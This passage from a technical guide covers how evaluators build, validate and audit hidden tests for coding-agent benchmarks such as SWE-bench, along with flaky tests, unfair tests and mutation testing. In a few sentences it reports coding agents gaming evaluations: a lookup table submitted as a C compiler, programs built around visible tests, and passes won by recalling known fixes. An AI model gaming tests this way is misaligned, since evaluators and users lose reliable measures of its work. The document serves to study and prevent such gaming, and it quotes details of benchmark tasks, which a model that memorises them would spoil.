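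The evaluator can generate hundreds of lists instead of choosing each example by hand, and check a property that should hold for all of them. For instance, changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median. The starting code fails this test, since it returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4. But the mean has this property too, so code that wrongly returned the mean would pass. Another property of the median is that at least half the numbers are no larger than it and at least half are no smaller. The starting code's result has this property on every list, so a test of it would miss the bug. Properties are useful when nobody can easily calculate the exact answer, but the evaluator usually needs several and must check each against the original bug.

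The evaluator can also run the reference solution on the generated inputs and require the patch to produce the same output. This turns every incidental choice in the reference solution into a requirement, so the generator must produce only inputs that the statement covers. In this example, it should never produce an empty list.

A mistake in the reference solution becomes a mistake in the tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) guards against this in a collection of 26,600 programming-contest problems. A language model writes programs that generate inputs and a validator that discards any input breaking the problem's rules. The researchers then run up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accept the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For 25.4% of the problems, comparing the text of two outputs isn't enough, for example because the answer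 is a set whose elements can come in any order. For these problems, the model writes a function to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

Random inputs alone often miss the hard cases. He and colleagues describe a problem about sums of distances in a tree, where a slow method finishes in time on typical random trees and fails only when the tree is one long chain. They ask the model to describe flawed solutions first and then write a generator for inputs that would make those solutions fail. The agreement check is harder to copy for bug fixes than the generators and validators are, because bug fixes rarely come with eight independent solutions. Whatever the method, the evaluator should fix the random seed (the number that determines which inputs the generator produces) so that every patch is run on the same tests.

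### Choosing pass-to-pass tests

Most pass-to-pass tests come from the repository's existing suite. Any test that passes before the fix but fails afterwards needs a closer look. It may expect the buggy behaviour, such as a result of 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, in which case it must be removed. Or the reference solution may have broken something.

The evaluator can run the whole existing suite or only the tests nearest the bug. The whole suite can catch damage in distant parts of the program, but it takes longer and includes more tests that might fail for unrelated reasons. Even the whole suite may not test every requirement. If no existing test checks that `median` leaves the caller's list unchanged, the evaluator writes one, and it will be pass-to-pass because the starting code already behaves correctly.

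### The validation runs

The evaluator now runs the tests on several versions of the code for which the right verdict is already known.

The untouched starting code must fail every fail-to-pass test, and the bug must be the cause of each failure. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds tasks automatically, judged test runs by their exit codes, and manual inspection found false fail-to-pass cases. In one, a structural error had kept the test files from running, and once the reference patch removed it, all 21 tests ran and passed. The evaluator therefore has to read the failure message. For the median function, the message should show that it returned 3 where the test expected 2.5, not that Python couldn't find a file.

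The reference solution must pass every hidden test. If it fails one, either the test is too strict or the solution is wrong, and the task statement determines which.

An empty patch must fail. It leaves the same code as the untouched repository, but it goes through the whole grading process, from applying the patch to reading the results. It can therefore expose a grader that counts "no tests ran" as success, or a task with nothing to check. *Veritas* tested the grading of 146 customer-service tasks for airlines and banks, where an agent works on a database. On 24 of them, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of those, the grader doesn't check the agent's messages either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

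A deliberately bad fix must pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Veit (2026), in *Good Tech, Messy Spec*, calls it the "bad candidate" and writes one by hand for each of 17 security tasks. One task concerns a project-management service that lets users from one company see another company's projects. The bad candidate closes the leak but responds with "Forbidden", which reveals that the project exists. A design document in the repository requires "Not found" instead. The bad candidate also lets any user change a project's billing code. Veit ran the visible and hidden tests on the starting code, the bad candidate and the good candidate for all 17 tasks, and all 51 checks came out as intended. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then made eight attempts at the project-management task, and all eight failed because they put no limits on which fields each kind of user could change, a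 mistake the bad candidate also contains.

These four runs don't ensure that the hidden tests accept other correct solutions. A junior developer who tried Veit's task restricted the billing code so that it silently ignored forbidden changes, which Veit describes as a defensible choice, but the hidden test expected an error. Running the tests against a second correct solution that works differently can expose such a conflict.

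Che and colleagues require one for each task. For the median, another correct patch averages the entries at positions `(n - 1) // 2` and `n // 2` of the sorted list of length `n`. When `n` is odd, these are the same entry, but averaging still returns a decimal, so the list 7, 1, 3 gives 3.0 instead of 3. The patch passes a test that compares numbers but fails one that compares printed text.

Che and colleagues also measured how much it helps to validate tasks with wrong solutions. When they first validated 36 tasks with correct solutions only, 127 of 666 broken solutions passed. They traced these passes to 24 missing checks in 19 tasks. Adding the checks changed only three results among the nine models they then compared, all from pass to fail, so the gaps had barely affected the scores. But missing checks in about half the tasks are a serious problem for an evaluator deciding whether to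 accept a single patch.

Finally, the evaluator can let a few agents try the task before it goes into use. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, four coding models attempt each candidate task, and reviewers read the results for faults that the reference solution didn't reveal. If they find a fault, the task goes back to the stage that caused it, and validation starts again.

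### Unstable tests

A test is flaky if it can give different results on the same code. If each of 100 tests fails at random just 1% of the time, independently of the others, the suite will reject a correct patch about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes two causes of inconsistent test results. Some tests depend on chance, such as the timing of two processes. Others depend on what an earlier run left behind, just as typing "1+1" into a calculator twice without clearing it gives the result of "1+11+1". Starting every test from the same state fixes the second problem. To deal with tests that depend on chance, the evaluator needs to run the tests on the reference solution repeatedly and repair or remove any that ever fail.

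Finding unstable tests takes many runs. In the example above, 100 runs would expose about 63 of the 100 unstable tests, and the remaining 37 would still reject a correct patch 31% of the time. After 300 runs, about five would remain, and the rejection rate would be about 5%. *OpenHarmony Bench* requires only two passing runs for each test, which gives about a one in fifty chance of exposing a test that fails 1% of the time. In *GameEngineBench*, the reference solutions passed all 220 executions over two grading runs. This is weak evidence about any single test but reassuring evidence about the benchmark as a whole, since if the suites rejected their reference solutions 2% of the time on average, all 220 executions would pass only about once in 85 tries.

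Repeated runs don't expose every flaky test. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) ran 137 tests that an earlier study had identified as flaky up to 100 times on different hardware, and 61 passed every time. Tests that look stable on the evaluator's machine may therefore fail on another, which is another reason to validate them in the same environment used to grade the agent.

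The patch itself can also make test results inconsistent. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found inconsistent results in 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, and the tests sometimes rejected even the reference solution. But in two tasks that involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, the reference solutions sorted the elements and passed reliably. Some of the models' patches didn't sort them and passed only on some runs, a problem that repeated runs of the reference solution could not have revealed.

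It also makes the common-sense remedy of rerunning failed tests risky. Suppose the evaluator reruns a failed test up to twice and accepts the patch if any run passes. A patch that gets the order right half the time would then pass 87.5% of the time instead of 50%. When results are mixed, it is safer to find out whether the test or the patch is at fault.

### Freezing the task

Once the runs are clean and stable, the evaluator freezes all parts of the task together. In Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, for example, each task is a folder containing the repository's name and exact version, the prompt, instructions for rebuilding the environment, the hidden tests and the reference solution. The reference solution is included only so that reviewers can check the task, and is not used in grading. If the code, prompt, tests or environment change later, the evaluator has to repeat the validation.

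If an agent built the task, the evaluator should rerun it from scratch in a clean container rather than rely on the agent's report that everything works, as *BenchMeUp* (2026) recommends. The rerun only confirms that the checks run, so someone still has to read a sample of them to see whether they check the right thing.

### How SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified built their tests

SWE-bench (2023) worked in nearly the opposite order. Jimenez and colleagues took the task statements, solutions and tests from existing projects rather than writing their own. They started with about 93,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for a project, and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed a test file. The text of the issue became the task statement. A script assigned changes to files with words like "test" in their path to the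 hidden tests and all other changes to the reference solution.

The researchers required at least one fail-to-pass test per task. They also discarded tasks where the run on the original code produced errors typical of missing names, because these suggested that the tests used functions introduced by the fix, whose names no agent could guess. 2,294 tasks remained. The pass-to-pass tests came from the same test files, with a median of 51 per task.

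This is an efficient way to collect thousands of real bugs, but the validation covers only the untouched code and the reference solution. Nobody tried a wrong patch or checked whether the statement contained what the tests required. About 60% of the tasks have a single fail-to-pass test. If the median bug had entered SWE-bench with only the user's example as its test, a patch that returned the mean would have counted as a solution.

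SWE-bench Verified (2024) added the human check on the statement. OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of them gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague statements and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other problems, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, then chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within each level of difficulty, so the increase was not only because the tasks were easier.

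The labels dealt mainly with false rejections. The developers could mention in a free comment that a test was easy to game, but no label recorded whether the tests would accept wrong work. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good task, a SymPy function crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new line in the hidden test checks exactly that expression. The annotators gave the test the best possible label because it would accept every correct solution. But it would also accept a patch with a special case for that expression, which the agent could read in the bug report.

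The human check also missed some basic faults. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) reran the tests of the 500 tasks, couldn't recreate the environment for 7, and dropped another 44 because their tests either didn't go from failing to passing or didn't run any line of the fix. Later audits found more faults in the set.

### Benchmarks with newly written tasks

Several later benchmarks begin with the statement, as the procedure in this section does. The people who write the 113 tasks in *DeepSWE* are often maintainers of the projects involved. They write the prompt, the solution and the tests. According to Epoch AI, they never submit the solutions to the public project, which limits the chance that a model has seen them in training. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* runs its finished tests on later public versions of each repository and drops any task whose complete target someone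 has already implemented there.

Writing tests specifically for the task also changes what they can require. A *DeepSWE* test can't assume one developer's internal names, so the prompts don't have to list them and are about half as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tasks from existing pull requests. This approach takes more labour and yields fewer tasks. Che and colleagues started with roughly 200 ideas, of which 122 survived construction and checking, and admitted 72.

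New tasks also tend to differ from ordinary bug fixes. Shi acknowledges that *DeepSWE* has too few tasks that involve tracking down a bug, because it favours long projects. For ordinary bug fixes, a project's own history is still the richest source of realistic bugs, and an evaluator can take a bug from there and write a new task statement and hidden tests for it.

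## When hidden tests reject correct work

Suppose the developers of the median function had put part of their fix into a new helper called `middle_pair`, and one of their tests imported it by name. An agent that can run the test sees an error about the missing `middle_pair`, adds a function with that name and passes. Without access to the test, an agent has no reason to choose that name, so it fails even if its median is right for every list.

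Hiding a test makes it more likely to reject correct work. An agent can read the names, formats and messages that a visible test requires, even if the task statement omits them. If the test is hidden, the agent has to find them in the statement or the existing code, or guess.

False rejections also make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have tests that no agent can pass without a lucky guess. An agent that solves 30% of the other 90 tasks fails 63 of them, so the faulty tasks account for 10 of its 73 failures, or 14%. An agent that solves 95% of the other tasks fails 4.5 of them on average, so the faulty tasks account for 10 of its 14.5 failures, or 69%.

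### Too narrow and too wide

A test is too narrow if it enforces one implementation when others would also be correct, as the test that imports `middle_pair` does. A test is too wide if it checks behaviour nobody asked for, such as a particular error for the empty list. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a real case of each, both from the 500 tasks the company had screened two years earlier.

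The narrow test comes from pylint, a Python code checker that includes pyreverse, a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the user never mentioned, and their test file imports it by name. If a patch reads the hints correctly but doesn't define a function with that name, Python can't load the test file, and every test in it fails.

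The wide test comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The developers fixed this and two problems from older reports in a single change that made the function work when p isn't prime. The task statement contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two.

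Some narrow tests are harder to recognise because they seem to check behaviour. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program's help text leaves out one option. The test calls the function `usage()` and looks for the option in the text it returns, but the function printed the text until the developers' fix made it return the text instead. A patch that adds the missing option to the printed text therefore fails, even though it gives users what they asked for. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes another case, in which a date field in the web framework Django crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the exact result `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

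### What the audits counted

OpenAI found the pylint and SymPy faults when it audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It chose these tasks because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems.

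That percentage applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults should be concentrated. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true total could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks. Its builders had anticipated that hidden tests might reject correct work. According to the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, human experts wrote a problem statement for each task and a list of requirements that specified the expected behaviour but not how to implement it. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks.

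OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered these tasks. In one, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarises as about 30%.

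It sorts the faults into four categories. It now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the task statement instead of the test, and an evaluator can repair either. The third category is misleading prompts, which contradict the tests. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, for example, the statement shows a line that starts with one space, but the tests require two.

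The fourth category, low-coverage tests, is for the opposite error, in which incomplete work passes. The agent review judged low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Without those tasks, the two totals are 23.3% and 24.7%, so the reviews nearly agree on how often the tests require something that the statement omits or contradicts.

Other audits report very different figures, largely because they count different things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. About half of those had defects in the grading machinery or the environment. Only 141 had tests with unstated requirements and 15 had task statements that contradicted the tests, together 21% of the benchmark.

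In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and looked for mismatches between the developers' change and the report it was meant to resolve. They found mismatches in 68 tasks (13.6%), but in 30 of these the developers' change was itself incomplete or introduced new bugs. They recorded only one test that demanded an exact wording, while OpenAI classed 49 of its 138 tasks as having narrow tests of some kind. Mismatches were more common among the hardest tasks, affecting 41.2% of those that none of 131 agents had solved, compared with 5.7% of those that more than 100 had solved.

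The LessWrong essay *Every benchmark is broken* reports an independent audit of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered the instructions, then personally checked the 15 low-rated tasks. Two were false alarms, and the author lacked the expertise to judge three others. The audit looked for tests that accept too much, so a task with an unfairly strict test could still get the top rating. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re looked for a wider range of defects in the same 89 tasks and found them in 28. Repairing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking.

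| Audit | Tasks | What counted as a fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Serious problems in the tests or the statement | 59.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | A developers' change that doesn't match the report | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Tests that would fail some reasonable fix | 23% |
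| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Tests that would fail some reasonable fix | 35% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Strict or weak tests, vague or misleading statements | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | All of those, plus faults in grading and environment | 66% |
| *Every benchmark is broken* | 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Weak tests | 17% flagged, some wrongly |
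| Buchanan and colleagues | 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Faults in instructions, tests or environment | 31% |

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found wrongful rejections to be rarer than the other audits did. Maintainers of the original projects reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified and found only one issue (3.7%) on which the automated grader had rejected valid patches. The sample is too small to refute the other audits, since one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Also, the maintainers were judging whether they would merge a patch, a stricter standard than whether it fixes the bug.

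### The dispute over unstated requirements

These audits mostly assume that a test should require only what the agent could have known. jonathanpgabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, questions whether that standard produces good benchmarks. In the essay's experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote a minimal clone of Git that passed some simple tests but let users commit and modify files outside the repository, a fault the essay calls repository escape. Nothing in the instructions ruled this out, so by the usual standard a test for it would be too strict.

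The usual fix is to add a sentence to the task description forbidding the behavior. But an evaluator who does this for every danger and edge case ends up testing instruction-following. People expect a developer they hire to think of such things unprompted, and jonathanpgabor suspects that this helps explain why agents improve faster on benchmarks than in real use. The essay therefore recommends leaving out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and seeing which ones agents miss. In a few runs on the same task, the stronger GPT-5.2-codex did better on average but still allowed repository escape 75% of the time.

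Fairness still matters, because an agent that fails such a test may have shown poor judgement or made a different but reasonable choice, and the score is the same either way. An agent can also pass by remembering the project's real fix from its training. One reader of the essay objected that a sensible developer might well leave the escape check out of a first version, especially without knowing what the clone was for.

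Aggarwal and Hu take a middle position, counting a detail as settled if the statement gives it or leaves only one reasonable choice. A test may therefore rely on conventions that any competent developer would follow. Whether it may require a check for repository escape then depends on whether a competent developer could reasonably omit that check, and jonathanpgabor and the reader disagree about this.

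An evaluator can often resolve this by adding context to the task statement instead of the requirement itself. If the statement mentions that strangers will use the clone on files they don't trust, a competent developer has to prevent repository escape, but the agent still has to work that out. Another option is to let the agent question a second model that has fuller instructions and reveals only what the agent asks about.

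The dispute matters less to someone who only has to accept or reject a patch. Nobody should merge a Git clone that can overwrite files elsewhere on the disk, whatever the task statement required. The evaluator can reject the patch without counting the failure against the agent.

### Making the tests fair

The simplest remedy is to state the interface, meaning every name, argument, file path, format and message that the tests depend on. Dan and colleagues required the task statement to describe any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. One of their tasks involves vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the test required it to report `Sample`, but agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`. No agent had solved the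 task before the engineers added that the scanner should remove the `.app` ending. All five systems in their comparison solved it after the change.

Too much detail in the instructions gives the solution away. The instructions for another task, from the email service Tutanota, specified which block of which function to edit. The repaired instructions describe only which errors the application should raise. Dan and colleagues discarded a task if a test depended on how the developers happened to write their fix, because stating that requirement would have revealed the fix. To check repaired instructions, they gave them to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's work passed the hidden tests.

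Evaluators can find missing requirements by tracing each assertion in the tests to a sentence in the statement. Aggarwal and Hu use language models for this. The model lists everything the fail-to-pass tests require, including each function, value, order and message. It marks each item as settled by the statement, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open item, it must describe a reasonable and correct fix that would fail the tests, or explain why there isn't one.

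In one Django task, the bug report describes a filter that fails to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed. One assertion in the hidden tests adds two lazy integers outside the filter, but nothing in the bug report implies that this should work.

Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both classify it as overspecified. On tasks already labelled unfair or fair from earlier evidence, this rule flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the fair ones, so requiring agreement removed most of the false alarms. But the fair tasks were clear cases that nearly every leading agent had solved, so the error rate on borderline tasks could well be higher.

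The evaluator should also run the tests on several independently written correct solutions, because one extra solution may not expose every unfair assumption. If a third of competent developers would make a choice that the tests reject, one extra solution has a 33% chance of revealing it, three have a 70% chance, and five have an 87% chance. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The agent set-up whose tests caught the most incorrect patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

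The extra solutions need to come from different people, or at least from different models, because related agents may make the same choices. In four of the supposedly fair tasks, both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges found that the tests enforced an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the leading agents had made the required choice.

If a detail doesn't matter to the user, the evaluator can loosen the assertion instead of adding the detail to the statement. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) loosened a test that required a program to convert text from one internal format to another. The new test still checks that text already in the second format stays unchanged. Three patches by a Claude Opus model that failed the old test pass the new one.

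Aggarwal and Hu tried loosening tests on a larger scale. They collected 2,186 patches, written by 30 leading agents, that had failed the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks without breaking anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the judges had objected to. The researchers kept a loosened version only if the original code still failed it, the reference solution passed it, and patches that had solved the original task still passed. Under the loosened tests, 61% of the collected patches passed.

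Weaker tests accept more patches whether or not the original tests were unfair. As a control, the researchers therefore had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed the loosened versions. Most of these passes came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had accepted incomplete work.

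The difference between 61% and 29% suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct patches, but it doesn't establish how many, because loosened tests can also accept wrong patches. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain in agents' scores, up to 12 percentage points, as an upper bound.

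Dan and colleagues object on principle to loosening tests, because it changes what the benchmark measures. They corrected statements and discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. That makes sense for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, which can lose some. An evaluator judging a single patch can't discard the task, and has to decide whether the user would care about the detail that made the test fail. Tightening tests can also make them reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that one project to strengthen SWE-bench Verified had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the reference solution.

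Finally, experts should review the failures, beginning with tasks that every strong agent fails. Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on each task and had a language model judge whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which they had missed when comparing the task statements with the tests and reference solutions. Some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. But the engineers who checked the flags from both methods rejected them for 45 of 200 tasks, so a model's judgment that a test is faulty isn't enough to overturn a failure. The reviewer also has to read the patch, because one that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason.

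*SWE-Bench ProMax* tries to prevent both narrow and wide tests while its tasks are being built. The tasks come from refactoring commits, whose messages can be as short as "refactor auth module". Experts, with help from language models, write a new statement that specifies which components should change, how, and what behaviour must stay the same. They remove tests that enforce implementation details or go beyond the refactoring. They then check that a correct solution would satisfy the statement and that the statement doesn't allow unintended solutions, and a final review checks for requirements that are still unstated. However, the experts can see the reference solution and the tests as they write, so they can easily assume something an outsider wouldn't know. A blind implementation like the one Dan and colleagues required would help catch such omissions.

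## Making the defects to inject

The wrong versions of the median function, such as the one that returns the mean for even lists, came from someone thinking about likely mistakes. That works for one function, but measuring how much a test suite misses usually takes more defects than anyone wants to write by hand. A program can generate thousands of small defects for almost nothing, and a language model can write fewer but more lifelike ones. Both start from correct code, which here is the reference solution:

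```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

### Stubs and single edits

The crudest defect is a stub like the ones in *SWE Atlas*, such as `return None` in place of the whole function body. It needs one run per function but exposes only tests that don't check the function at all.

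Rule-based tools make finer changes by applying mutation operators, which are fixed rules for altering one kind of expression. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 operators adapted from the Python tools mutmut, MutPy and Cosmic Ray. The table shows six of them applied to the median function and what each mutant returns for two lists.

| Operator | Before | After | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 1, 3 |
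|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference solution) | | | 2.5 | 3 |
| Make a condition true | `if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:` | `if True:` | 3 | 3 |
| Make a condition false | `if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:` | `if False:` | 2.5 | 2 |
| Swap "equal" and "not equal" | `len(ordered) % 2 == 1` | `len(ordered) % 2 != 1` | 3 | 2 |
| Change a number | `ordered[middle - 1]` | `ordered[middle - 2]` | 2 | 3 |
| Change an arithmetic operator | `ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]` | `ordered[middle - 1] - ordered[middle]` | −0.5 | 3 |
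| Return nothing | `return ordered[middle]` | `return None` | 2.5 | None |

Other operators change `>` to `>=`, swap `and` with `or`, or replace the line that raises an error with one that does nothing. Some operators expose gaps in the tests more often than others. When Li and colleagues mutated the reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, 209 rule-based mutants survived the benchmark's tests, and 55 of those came from the rule that makes a condition false.

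The first mutant in the table brings back the original bug. The two lists together kill all six mutants, for a mutation score of 100%. But the patch that returns the mean for lists of even length passes on both, and none of the 32 operators turns a median into a mean.

### Combined changes

A tool can also make several edits at once. In the last line of the median function, changing `middle - 1` to `middle - 2` makes the result for 1, 2, 3, 4 come out as 2. Changing the other index from `middle` to `middle + 1` makes it 3. A test with that list kills both mutants. But with both edits in place, the function averages 1 and 4 and returns the correct 2.5. A less evenly spaced list, such as 10, 1, 3, 2, exposes the error because the function returns 5.5 instead of 2.5.

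Pairs like this are useful but take a lot of searching to find. Twenty possible edits make 190 pairs, and most pairs fail the same tests as their individual edits.

### Defects written by a language model

A language model can write mistakes that no rule covers, especially if it has a real one to imitate. Wang and colleagues search 130,000 real bug fixes for code similar to the code they want to mutate, and show the model the matching bug. In one case, the retrieved bug confused rows with columns, and the model changed `getRowCount()` to `getColumnCount()` in a charting program. For 1,991 real Java bugs, they checked whether the tests that reveal each bug also detect the mutants made for it. The rate was 92.61%, compared with 57.86% for an earlier method that always shows the model the same examples and 31.99% for one that shows it none.

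In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) mutate a program's description instead of its code. They replace one word and have GPT-3.5 implement the altered description. One function was supposed to sort the values at even positions in a list and leave the others alone. After "even" was changed to "odd", the model wrote a function that sorted the values at odd positions, as a programmer might after misreading the request. The method had a modest advantage on the 29 short programs tested. Tests chosen to kill all of its mutants also killed 81.7% of the hardest mutants from every method in the study, compared with 77% for tests chosen to kill mutants made by editing the code.

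*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows its model to change only one line per mutant, partly because unrestricted models write more code that doesn't compile. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) avoids model-written mutants so that the defects don't depend on any model under test. If the same model writes both the tests and the defects, any edge case it misses will be missing from both, and the mutation score will be too high.

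Someone worried about one kind of failure can prompt a language model for defects of that kind. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that does this for privacy. ACH gives the model Llama 3.1 a class (a unit of code) from one of Meta's apps, the tests for that class, and a code change that illustrates an earlier privacy fault. It prompts the model to write a new version of the class with a similar fault in each method. ACH keeps the new version only if it compiles and passes the existing tests, since only a defect that the tests miss shows where they need strengthening. It then prompts the model to judge whether the two versions always behave the same. If the model judges that they don't, ACH prompts it for tests that pass on the original and fail on the new version.

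For 10,795 classes, the model generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. ACH classified 4,660 of these as changing the program's behaviour and generated 571 new tests from them. Of the new tests, 277 covered no additional lines of code, so a tool that keeps only tests that increase line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Asking for a particular kind of defect evidently doesn't guarantee tests relevant to that concern, although the other tests may still be useful.

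### Real bugs and broken requirements

The most realistic defects are bugs that developers have already made. Undoing a bug fix restores the bug, so every bug-fix task comes with one realistic defect, its starting code. But the supply is limited, and developers often mix a fix with unrelated changes that the evaluator has to separate. If they also added a test for the bug, that test will catch the restored bug. A reverted fix is therefore more informative about a new test suite whose author hasn't seen that test.

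Another method is to take the list of requirements and break them one at a time. The median function must leave the caller's list unchanged. Replacing the line `ordered = sorted(values)` with these two lines violates that requirement and no other:

```python
    values.sort()
    ordered = values
```

This mutant still returns the right median for every list, so only a test that inspects the list afterwards kills it. Injecting one such defect per requirement shows which requirements have no test, which a hundred edits to the arithmetic would not do. The benchmark TestSuiteBench uses mutants based on requirements, while SWE-Mutation uses mutants made by agents.

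### Whether simple defects stand in for real ones

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real mistakes are usually small departures from the right code. The second, the coupling effect, is the claim by DeMillo and colleagues that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Some complex faults still escape. For example, testing the median function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 catches each of the two wrong indices alone but misses them in combination.

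*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just and colleagues, 2014) tested whether test suites that kill more mutants also catch more real bugs. It used 357 real faults from five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. Mutant detection and real-fault detection were correlated, independently of how much of the code each suite ran.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) attribute correlations between mutants killed and real bugs found to test suite size. A suite of 200 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs than a suite of 20, so both numbers can rise together even if killing mutants has little to do with finding bugs. Comparing suites of the same size removes this effect.

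*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 rule-based mutants with 144 real faults. Only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, meaning roughly that the same tests detect both. About half the faults had at least one such mutant. A surviving mutant can therefore point to a real gap in the tests, but a suite that kills 90% of mutants doesn't necessarily catch 90% of bugs.

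These studies examine people's mistakes, and the first assumption is less reliable for coding agents. Some of their errors are small, but no small edit to a real compiler would produce the lookup table that Codex submitted as a C compiler.

Agents also leave out parts of a fix. Li and colleagues describe a change to the web framework Django that altered the output of a function called `escape()`. A second function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that formatting, so the developers updated both. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed every test. A mutant that altered the `urlize()` change in the reference solution also passed the tests. Mutating the complete fix can therefore reproduce some omissions, because it contains the code that the agent left out. It probably can't reproduce programs that an agent has built around the visible tests, so the evaluator still needs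 to write deliberately bad solutions for those.

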